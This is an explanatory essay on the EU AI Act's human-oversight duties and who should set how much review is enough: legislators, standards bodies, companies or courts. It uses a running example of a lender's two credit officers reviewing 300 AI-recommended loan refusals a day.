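# Who should decide how much human intervention in AI is enough, and the risk of standards such as "reasonable" and "acceptable"

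## What the law asks of human intervention, and what it leaves open

Many laws on artificial intelligence require that humans be able to intervene, meaning that they can check, change, reverse or stop what an AI system does or decides. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies this requirement to high-risk systems, which are those with certain listed uses, such as hiring, exam scoring and credit, or those in certain regulated products. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements. Legislators have often used words such as "effective", "appropriate" or "acceptable" without specifying how much intervention is enough. Somebody else then has to decide, and people disagree about who that should be.

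Suppose a consumer lender buys a scoring system from a software company. The system reads each loan application and recommends approval or refusal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, so the lender's staff will have to oversee the system. It recommends 300 refusals a day, and the lender has two credit officers who each work seven hours. They have less than three minutes per refusal if they read them all, or 28 minutes if they read one in ten. They could also send out every refusal letter and reopen a case only when an applicant complains. A manager could call any of these "oversight". What must the officers do for the lender to comply with the law?

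### The parts of an intervention threshold

The intervention threshold for a given use is the minimum amount and quality of human intervention that counts as compliance. It has several parts, and the lender would need an answer on each.

One part is coverage, or which decisions a person must see. These could be all refusals, only those close to the cut-off score, or a random sample. They could include approvals too, since a loan the borrower cannot repay also does harm. Another part is timing, or whether the officer looks before or after the refusal takes effect. A later review can correct the lender's file but still come too late for an applicant who needed the money that week.

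Human intervention also depends on how much time and information the officer gets. If she sees only a score and a red flag, she can do little except agree, but if she also sees the payslips, the main reasons for the score and the system's known error rate, she has grounds to disagree. Finally, it depends on whether she knows lending well enough to recognise a bad refusal and can change it on her own authority. An officer who must write a memo for every override, but nothing when she agrees, has less power in practice than her job description suggests.

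With a fixed number of staff, doing more of one part means doing less of another. A rule that an officer must read every refusal would settle coverage, but the lender's two officers would still have only their three minutes. If a legislator regulates only one part, the company may save money on the others.

### Oversight and control

Some writers use different words for human intervention depending on when it happens. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for intervention that happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance. Oversight detects failures, repairs them, or gives the firm a reason to avoid the next one. An officer who must approve each refusal before it is sent is exercising control, while one who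 audits last month's refusals or hears appeals against them is exercising oversight.

The line is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active" oversight, in which a person watches the system live and steps in, and they accept that this requires some means of control. They also accept that a manager can describe the same arrangement either way. For example, a factory's quality inspectors can be seen as part of the production system or as overseers of it. They argue that the firm should state which method it relies on, and for which risk.

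The distinction between human control and later oversight matters because the two methods have different requirements. Control by a person needs attention, understanding and enough time to act. Without them, as Manheim and Homewood warn, the person merely approves what the computer has already decided. Oversight after the event needs a way to detect the failure and a way to undo it. Banks can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer if they catch it in time. A wrongly refused loan is harder to detect, because there is no repayment record to show that the applicant would have repaid.

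The AI Act uses one phrase, "human oversight", for all of this. The powers that overseers must have under Article 14 include stopping the system, which is control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, and reversing an output, which they can do long after the decision. The lender cannot tell from the phrase alone where to put its two officers.

### The wording of the Act

Article 14 begins with the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, contains the current text. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights,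 in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider builds the measures into the system, identifies them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work), or does both.

Paragraph 4 has the most detail. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the overseers to do five things:

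- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system tells them;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

All five are abilities, and all are subject to the words "as appropriate and proportionate". A credit officer could have all five and still agree with the system 300 times a day for a year. That record might mean that the system is very good or that the officer isn't really checking its decisions, and Article 14 contains no test for telling which.

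Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the lender. The lender must take "appropriate" measures to follow the provider's instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. But paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. If the instructions call for "review of adverse recommendations by qualified staff", the lender decides whether that review takes three minutes or 28. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, so it also writes the instructions.

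If financial services law already regulates a lender's internal governance, the lender fulfils the Act's monitoring duty by complying with those governance rules, but it must still assign competent people. Article 27 also requires deployers of credit-scoring systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, describe how they will implement human oversight, and notify the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) of the results. The regulator will therefore receive a description of what the two officers do, but the Act contains no figure to compare it with.

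How much risk reaches the officers depends on Article 9, which requires providers to run a risk management system. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. For risks they cannot eliminate, they must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The risk that remains after these measures is called the residual risk. Paragraph 5 of the final text requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes this judgement.

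*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the bill was still under negotiation, favoured 2023 amendments from the European Parliament that would have tied risk management and the acceptability of risk much more clearly to what is reasonable. In the final Article 9, "reasonably" remains in paragraph 3, which limits the provider's task to risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It does not appear beside "acceptable" in paragraph 5.

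The provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system. For credit scoring, it also carries out its own conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law before sale. Of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. A market surveillance authority may disagree with the provider later. Until then, the provider's judgment stands, and a judgment that the residual risk is small also supports light oversight, because Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks. Manheim and Homewood reject the idea that developers alone can define sufficient oversight. They want a written argument for each system, open to outside review, that identifies the risk, the method of supervision and how that method can fail.

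Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, but providers choose the values themselves. The provision concerns the performance of the system, and no similar provision covers the performance of the people who watch it.

So the Act gives the lender a fair amount of detail on its officers' competence and power, and some on the information they need. It doesn't specify how many minutes they should have for each case or what share of refusals they should see, and it contains little on whether they should see them before or after the letter goes out.

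### Fixed rules and relative standards

Lawyers distinguish two ways of writing a duty like this one, as a fixed rule or as a relative standard. With a fixed rule, such as "a credit officer must read every refusal before the letter goes out", the legislator settles the content in advance. With a relative standard, such as "staff must review refusals appropriately", the content depends on circumstances and on somebody's judgement. A lender can quickly check for itself whether it meets the fixed rule, but under the relative standard it can at most prepare a good argument that it complies.

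The Act has a few fixed rules on human intervention, such as the requirement in Article 14(5) that two people confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system. The rule on logs combines a relative standard with a fixed minimum, since deployers must keep them for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months.

Most of the rest is relative, and the relative words mean different things. "Effectively" concerns results, here whether the officers catch wrong refusals. "Commensurate" compares the effort with the risk. "Appropriate and proportionate" allows a provider to supply some of the five abilities in a weaker form where the use does not require more. "Acceptable" differs from the others because it concerns how many wrongly refused applicants a society should tolerate. Better data on the officers would help show whether they intervene effectively, but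 would not settle how many wrong refusals are acceptable.

A decent reason for writing the law this way is that Article 14 has to cover surgical robots, exam scoring and loans. Langer and colleagues observe that overseers of autonomous vehicles may need to stay vigilant for long periods, while those in hiring or credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning. Any single required number of minutes or share of decisions would be wrong for most of these jobs.

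The same position paper argues that without concrete and testable standards, providers and deployers cannot be sure that they comply, and small businesses without a compliance department may put off using AI at all. It adds that almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a firm can justify its choice in hindsight as the best one possible. The paper offers no data on how often either happens. Both could happen at once, though in different firms, since the uncertainty would deter cautious firms and leave bolder ones free to do as they like.

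### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its main effect on human intervention is to delay the duties. Those for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in the regulated products of Annex I now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Articles 9, 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind the lender or its supplier.

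The Act's high-risk rules may not apply in 2027 either. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the rules take effect, they cover that system only once someone significantly changes its design. The exemption also covers copies of the same type and model sold later. A lender could therefore keep using a scoring model from 2026 with no duty under Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. "Significant" is another relative standard, and it leaves open how much retraining would count. The exemption is not open-ended for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

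The amending regulation does not change the text of Articles 9, 14 or 26, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows no changes to them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the reform "more cosmetic than real" and thinks it mainly gave Brussels more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but a critic who thinks it demands too little could also call the reform cosmetic where these three articles are concerned.

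Some surrounding provisions did change. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They must now take measures to support that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary" competence, so the lender cannot rely on the softer wording for its two officers. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit requirements such as Articles 9 and 14 because product law already protects people at least as well. That power does not cover credit scoring.

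The change that matters most to the lender is in Article 96, which now requires the Commission's guidelines to cover Article 26 as well as the requirements for providers. This gives the Commission a chance to explain what a deployer's staff should do. In the preamble, the legislators blame the delay partly on missing standards and guidance, and they call for both in good time so that EU countries do not interpret the same rules differently.

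Guidelines are one of several ways to set the threshold, and there are four main candidates to set it. A legislator or regulator could set it in advance for each use, so that every lender faces the same threshold. A standards body could specify it in a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the law until someone shows otherwise. The company could also set a threshold for its own use, with an auditor to check that the threshold is defensible and that staff keep to it. Or a court could decide afterwards, in a dispute over a particular refusal, whether the officers did enough.

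## The case for fixed lines in legislation and regulation

If a legislator or regulator sets the threshold for human intervention in advance, a lender knows which refusals its officers must read and what they must be able to do about them. Supporters of this approach argue that how much human judgement a lender owes its applicants is a political question. Reviewing more refusals means fewer people are wrongly denied a loan, but it costs money, which borrowers pay back in higher interest, and it can delay loans to people who qualify. Supporters argue that data cannot settle how many wrong refusals are acceptable, so the choice should belong to people whom voters can remove.

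The lender is badly placed to decide how much human review is enough. It pays for the review, while the applicant bears most of the harm from a mistake. It also knows better than any regulator what careful review would cost, so under a standard such as "proportionate" it can overstate that cost to justify a less careful review. Once a fixed rule is in force, the lender gains nothing by overstating the cost.

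Competition makes this worse. Suppose the lender wants its officers to spend ten minutes on each of the 300 daily refusals. That would take 50 hours a day, so it would need eight officers instead of two. A rival that keeps two officers can charge less, and the careful lender loses customers. A rule that binds both lenders removes this competitive disadvantage.

Compliance with a fixed line is also easier for outsiders to check. An inspector or a lawyer acting for a refused applicant can compare the system's logs with the rule "an officer must open every refusal file before the letter goes out". The rule also helps the officer, who can point to it if her manager tells her to hurry. If it required only "appropriate" review, she would have to argue with her manager about what that meant.

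### Kaplow's comparison of costs

Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. Under a standard, a court or authority does this only after people have acted, so people must predict the result beforehand. With either form, someone must find out, for example, how much human review is worth having in consumer lending. A legislature can do that research once and write a rule, or it can set a standard and leave each lender to pay lawyers to guess and a court to investigate again when a dispute arises.

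A rule therefore usually costs more to write, and a standard usually costs more to follow and enforce. Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how often the same situation comes up.

In an invented example, a rule costs 2 million to write and 100 per case to apply. A standard costs only 0.2 million to write, because legislators only have to agree on a word, but 1,000 per case to apply. The rule costs 1.8 million more to write and saves 900 per case, so the two cost the same at 1,800,000 / 900 = 2,000 cases. Above that number, the rule is cheaper.

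| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.05 million | 0.7 million |
| 2,000 | 2.2 million | 2.2 million |
| 10,000 | 3 million | 10.2 million |

A "case" here is a time when someone has to work out what the law requires, such as when a lender designs its review process or an authority examines a complaint. A single loan refusal would not normally count, because the lender works out its procedure once and then repeats it. A market with thousands of lenders would still pass 2,000 cases quickly. An unusual system that a dozen hospitals use probably never would, so a standard would suit it better.

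The state pays to write the rule, while companies and the people who sue them pay much of the cost of each case. A ministry that looks only at its own budget will therefore prefer the standard even at 10,000 cases, where in this example the standard costs society more than three times as much as the rule.

Kaplow's other main point is that when people can find out cheaply what the law requires, more of them do so and act on it. A small lender that cannot afford a legal opinion on what "proportionate" means will guess, and a court's later explanation comes too late for applicants the lender has already refused. Fixed rules can therefore improve compliance as well as reduce legal fees.

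He also treated when a law gets its content as a separate question from how detailed it is. A rule can have many branches and a judge can apply a standard crudely, so it is fair to compare a rule only with a standard of similar detail. The common complaint that rules cover too much or too little tends to rest on comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard.

In the example, the rule saves 900 per case, so if its poor fit causes more than 900 of extra harm in the average case, the standard is cheaper however many cases there are. A legislator deciding how to regulate human intervention in AI therefore needs to know how similar the cases are as well as how many there are. Lenders that refuse consumer loans do fairly similar work, whereas the high-risk systems in the AI Act vary widely. Kaplow's analysis supports fixed lines for particular uses much better than it supports one line for all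 of them.

### Lines that lawmakers have already drawn

The AI Act sets one such line for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium lawfully uses such a system to find banned fans, it may not turn somebody away based on a match that only one guard has confirmed.

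Article 12 supports this rule by requiring the system to log who verified the result, so an inspector can check the names. The rule is still less strict than it first appears, because under the Act's preamble one of the two people may be the operator who ran the search, and an automatic log entry for each verification can be enough. The fixed rule also contains a relative standard, "necessary competence".

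The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the requirement can be lifted where a mistake would do the most damage. Police forces may have good reasons for wanting the exception, since they may not have time for a second check. The important point for this argument is that lawmakers made the exception in public and that national lawmakers must take responsibility for using it.

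Canada ties human intervention to the stakes of the decision. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, not to private lenders. Before a department uses an automated system, officials complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The resulting score places the system in one of four impact levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. At levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

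This approach uses a single table to settle coverage for a whole government. The lawmaker fixes the outcome for each score, but the department still has discretion because it scores its own system. The tool lowers the score if the department has taken enough measures to reduce the risk. A system with a raw score of 55% would start at level III, but with those measures it would drop to level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. That might be sensible, because a well-tested system with a good appeals process is less dangerous, but it also gives officials a reason to answer the questionnaire in their own favor. Departments have to publish the results, so outsiders can at least challenge the answers.

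California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in its rules on automated decision-making technology. The person must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties attached to it.

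The definition requires all three. A recruiter does not count if she understands a candidate's score and may overrule it but never opens the application, or if she reads everything carefully but has no power to change the result. The definition sets no minimum time for the review, so a business could still claim that a very quick look was an analysis.

If a business meets the definition of human involvement, its technology does not "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, and the duties on automated decisions, including notices and opt-outs, do not apply. Businesses therefore have a strong reason to claim that they meet the definition. An earlier draft would also have covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that part in 2025 after businesses objected. Supporters of fixed lines can say that the dispute at least took place in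 a public rulemaking, while opponents can say that industry got much of what it wanted anyway.

California's legislature went further for medical insurance. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The legislature acted after reports that insurers' doctors were rejecting claims in bulk.

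The licence makes this line easier to check than most. A regulator can look up whether the person who signed a denial was a physician, and the physician can lose the licence. But California limits how long insurers can take to reach these decisions without requiring the physician to spend a minimum amount of time reading the file.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows lines to be drawn later by regulation. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision is significant, people have rights to information, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires consideration of how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. With the approval of both Houses of Parliament,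 a minister may make regulations describing cases in which there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement.

The minister could, for example, specify that an officer who sees only a score is not meaningfully involved in a loan refusal. This rule would be fixed but narrow, and the government could add others as it learned how lenders worked. The minister could also specify that a brief check is enough, because the power allows either a high or a low threshold to be set without a new Act of Parliament.

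### Official guidance as a middle way

A regulator can also publish its interpretation of a relative standard without making that interpretation law. In Kaplow's terms, guidance does some of the work of defining the standard in advance, so companies have more to start from than a single word such as "reasonable", and the regulator avoids much of the effort of legislating. It can also revise guidance faster than a parliament can amend a statute. However, a company that follows the guidance can still lose in court.

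The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are the most relevant European example so far. They concern which systems are high-risk, which has to be decided before how much oversight those systems need. The Commission says a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by putting a person at the end of the process, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also be the reason for treating a system as low-risk.

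This is nearly the opposite of the approach in California and the UK, where enough human involvement takes a decision out of the rules on automated decisions. Companies have less to gain from a token reviewer under the European approach, at least when a system is being classified. The lender's supplier still has to provide adequate oversight under Article 14, but it can't argue that having two credit officers means none of the high-risk rules apply.

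There is a limited route out under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that do a listed high-risk job but have little influence on the outcome. The provider must show at least one of four things:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
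- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. In its examples, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but software that ranks documents by how useful they are to the decision probably can't, because the ranking is already a value judgement.

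The lender's scoring system would fail to qualify for the exemption on several grounds. It evaluates an applicant's economic situation, which is profiling. It also recommends approval or refusal, and the Commission considers that a specific recommendation plays a decisive role even if a human makes the final decision. A tool that only sorted payslips into folders would be much more likely to qualify.

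The guidelines come closest to setting an intervention threshold where they discuss "proper human review" under the third condition. The Commission interprets "proper" as "meaningful and comprehensive", which are also relative terms, but it adds two requirements that somebody could check. The reviewer must consider the system's result together with the elements that went into the original human assessment, and the system must provide information about any discrepancy as well as flag it. For example, if a system compares a teacher's grades with earlier grading patterns, the review would fall short if the reviewer saw only a red mark beside an essay. The reviewer would need to see how the grade departs from the pattern and go back to what the teacher considered.

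That passage covers only one exemption from the high-risk class. It does not define effective oversight under Article 14, but a regulator could reasonably use it as a starting point.

In the draft, the European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* nevertheless treats the draft as the most informative benchmark available for how authorities will act. A cautious provider will follow the draft because the authority that might investigate it is likely to do the same, but a provider with a strong case and money for litigation may prefer to depart from the draft and risk going to court.

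Guidance only helps if it arrives in time, and the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for the classification guidelines, publishing the draft on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version by the end of 2026, while SRD Rechtsanwälte found no formal timetable for adoption. The final version does not seem to have appeared by early December. The Commission has also promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. These matter more to the lender's two officers, and they do not seem to have appeared either.

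In November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that deployers such as the lender must complete before first use. Feedback is open until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the template once the Commission has finalised it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A common form should make it easier for an authority to compare fifty lenders' descriptions and see which of them has two officers for 300 refusals a day, though it won't set a minimum amount of review.

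### What can go wrong with fixed lines

Fixed rules go out of date as technology changes. A legislator might require credit officers to read each AI recommendation, but three years later lenders might use AI agents that gather the documents, question the applicant and draft the refusal. The rule would then not cover most of what the system does. The usual reply is to schedule revisions. Canada's government reviews its directive regularly and has amended it several times since 2019. The European Commission must review the AI Act's list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it without a full legislative procedure.

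That reply is sound but incomplete, because revising a rule costs money. In the invented example, suppose the legislator has to write the rule five times in ten years at full price, while the standard stays as it is. The rule's fixed cost rises to 10 million, and it becomes cheaper than the standard only after about 10,900 cases instead of 2,000. Later versions would probably cost less than the first, so this overstates the problem, but a fast-changing use needs far more cases to justify a rule.

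The quickest ways to revise a rule are also in tension with the democratic argument, because they go through ministers and agencies, over which voters have less control than they do over a parliament. The Commission can amend the high-risk list but cannot rewrite the oversight duties in Article 14. If it could, the threshold could keep up with technology more easily, but unelected officials would make more of the political choice.

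Another objection is that a single line fits some cases badly. Requiring two people to check every biometric match may be a sensible precaution at a stadium but a harmful delay where only one expert is available and somebody is in danger. Kaplow's distinction between when a law's content is set and how detailed it is mostly answers this objection, because lawmakers can set lines in advance and still vary them. They can write different lines for different uses, as Canada does with its levels, or add an exception, as the EU did in Article 14(5). However, each added line or exception makes the rule harder to write and follow, and people will try to qualify for the exceptions. The exception in Article 14(5) also depends on whether the requirement is "disproportionate", which brings back a relative standard where the fixed rule was inconvenient.

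A company can also comply on paper. Suppose a biometric system produces 100 false matches and each of two checkers would catch 80 of them. If the checkers work independently, about four false matches get past both. If the second checker copies the first, 20 get through. If neither pays attention, all 100 do, and the log still contains two signatures for every match. Even conscientious checkers tend to make the same mistakes with the same blurred photograph, so a second checker usually helps less than the calculation for independent checkers suggests.

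Supporters of fixed lines reply that this objection applies to rules about headcount, and that a rule can also specify powers, information and time. California's three-part definition already covers knowledge, analysis and authority. A legislator could add that the second checker must not see the first checker's answer, that the officer must have the applicant's documents on the same screen, or that no officer may review more than a set number of refusals in a day. These conditions are harder to fake than a signature, and software can record most of them.

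This is a strong reply, but lawmakers have mostly not acted on it. Article 14(5), the Canadian directive, the two Californian provisions and the UK Act all lack a minimum time for human review. Numerical limits are common in some other industries, so such rules can be written. A likely reason for the omission is that a number makes the cost visible. A ten-minute minimum would force the lender to hire six more officers or automate fewer refusals, and the legislator would have to defend that to lenders and borrowers. People who want accountable bodies to choose would count this as an advantage.

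An officer can satisfy a minimum review time by leaving a file open for ten minutes while she answers her email. No rule can guarantee that she thinks about the case, but a good one can ensure that she has the time, the documents and the power to disagree, and give an inspector a simple way to check. For a common and fairly uniform task such as reviewing loan refusals, a rule like this is considerably better than a standard such as "appropriate". The case for it is much weaker for a new or rare use, where legislators would have to choose the number of minutes before anyone knew how the work was done.

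## The case for technical standards bodies

The software company that supplies the lender's scoring system needs more detail than a legal phrase provides. Its engineers have to decide what a credit officer sees on the screen, how she overrides a recommendation, and how to test whether she notices a bad one. Supporters of technical standards bodies want specialists to answer these questions, because specialists know which safeguards work and can describe them in testable terms. A standard could, for example, define oversight as "effective" if officers catch a stated share of the wrong recommendations that a tester has planted among real ones. A committee of engineers and statisticians could probably agree on how many planted cases make such a test reliable, which a parliament would struggle to debate.

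Standards also let firms work to the same requirements across Europe. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European standards, have members in 34 countries, and each member must adopt a finished standard nationally, unchanged. A supplier can then build one product for Spain and Poland instead of asking an authority in each country what "proportionate" means.

A harmonised standard is voluntary, which makes it more flexible than a fixed rule. A supplier with an unusual product or a better method can ignore the standard and show in its own way that it complies with the Act. Most suppliers will prefer to follow the standard because it is safer and cheaper. In Kaplow's terms, the committee does the research once, in advance, and nobody has to apply the result to cases it doesn't fit.

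CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a set of training slides, describes a division of labour in which public authorities set the goals and private organisations work out how to reach them. The EU has made much of its product law this way since 1985, including the law on toys, machinery and medical devices. The arrangement is easiest to defend where the goal is clear and only the method is in doubt, but part of the dispute over human intervention in AI is about the goal itself.

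### From the Commission's request to legal effect

The procedure starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission lists the standards it wants, what they must contain and when they are due. The Commission sent its first request on AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025, after the Act had passed. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but accepting one commits them to delivering on time.

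Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, then writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who work in groups on subjects such as risk management or cybersecurity. European Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but do not write the standards or vote on them. The Commission counted seven of these officials in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

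When a draft is ready, it goes out for public enquiry. Anyone with an interest can comment through a national standards body, and the national members vote on the draft. The committee normally revises the text in response to the comments, and the members then hold a second, formal vote. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

At this point the standard has no special legal effect. The Commission checks whether it satisfies the request and the Act and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The citation creates the presumption of conformity, which for a standard on human oversight would apply only to the parts of Article 14 that the standard covers. A table at the back of each standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements.

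The presumption protects the supplier much more than the lender, because it covers the requirements for high-risk systems, while the lender's duties as a deployer come from Article 26. Buying a system that follows the standard would not settle whether two officers are enough for 300 refusals a day.

So far one standard has completed the procedure for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The standard covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the law. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The working group had agreed on the draft exactly a year earlier.

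This record weakens the claim that standards bodies can move faster than a parliament. More than three years passed between the first request and the first citation. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, found that the experts often had trouble agreeing even on which new standards to start and what they should cover. Such delays aren't unique to AI. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) put the average time to develop a European standard at six years, which the Commission wants to reduce to four.

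The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. In October 2025 the Commission was still collecting evidence for the reform that became the Digital Omnibus, and by the following July legislators had amended the Act, partly because the standards were late. A committee may well revise a standard faster than it wrote the first edition, since it has already agreed on the basic concepts, but this is still untested for AI.

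The delays also led CEN and CENELEC to shorten the procedure. In October 2025 their technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and decided that a standard that passes the enquiry vote can be published without the formal vote. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two bodies called the measures exceptional and temporary, and promised that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry.

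When the formal vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry wait for the next version of the standard. Suppose a consumer organisation objects that a draft would let officers review too many refusals an hour. If the national members approve the draft anyway, the first edition can still contain that problem, and suppliers that follow it will have the presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited it. JTC 21 is to start on the next version immediately after publication, but a correction that arrives years later will do little for refused applicants. The drafting group was also to consist of experts who were already active, which favours organisations that could afford to take part from the start. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that some experts in the working groups had raised concerns, and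 that the committee's chair had drawn up an implementation plan in response.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The standard that matters most to the lender's officers, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. In late 2025 the experts were covering human oversight, logging and transparency in a single document. By August 2026 human oversight had its own part, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and sells from €105.20. The free table of contents shows which questions the drafters took up.

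One clause concerns the "reaction timeframe". A credit officer may have days to stop a refusal letter, while the supervisor of a surgical robot may have less than a second, so a duty to intervene means little until someone works out how long the person has. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as it might be when software blocks a card payment while the customer is at the till. Two officers with 300 refusals a day would have good reason to read the next clause, "Overload and conflict", first.

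DIN's draft lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. These categories are close to Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control, and they would give the lender and its supplier terms to describe the oversight they have chosen. Reopening a file after a complaint is presumably retrospective review. If the system held back refusals close to the cut-off score until an officer had checked them, that would be intervention triggered by an alert.

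Automation bias has its own part, with one clause on awareness and another on testing, whereas Article 14 covers only awareness. If providers must test for the bias, they will have results an authority can ask to see, although the value of those results depends on how they run the test.

The draft also has a group of clauses on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including one on "limitations on residual risk". Without some limit, a supplier could sell a system that makes many mistakes and rely on the lender's officers to catch them. The heading gives no figure for how much risk may remain. The other headings likewise show that the drafters dealt with time, overload and bias, but not how strict they were.

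For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) of the Act requires two people to confirm a match. The draft adds detail that the Article lacks, with clauses on preventing the system from releasing unreviewed matches, on the reviewers' competence and on keeping them independent of each other.

Any harmonised standard can probably do only so much for the lender. The Commission assesses standards against a checklist under which requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company. The time an officer has for each file depends mostly on how many officers the lender employs, which is a question of resources. The supplier can design a screen that supports ten minutes of careful review, and can state in its instructions that officers need ten minutes, but a requirement for lenders to hire a certain number of officers would fit the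 checklist badly. However, the Commission does not seem to apply this criterion very strictly, since the quality management standard it cited in October is largely about how a provider organises itself.

The draft's scope raises a similar doubt. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the draft, the text is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service and is not specific to any sector. The committee therefore faces the same difficulty as the legislators did, because it can ask every provider to determine a reaction timeframe but can hardly set the same one for all of them.

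The German comment period ended on 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC had apparently not announced the enquiry result by early December. If the vote was positive, they could publish the standard without a formal vote, and the Commission would then have to decide whether to cite it.

### Where the decision on acceptable risk ends up

Article 9 of the Act does not set a level of acceptable risk. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard known as prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but also "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

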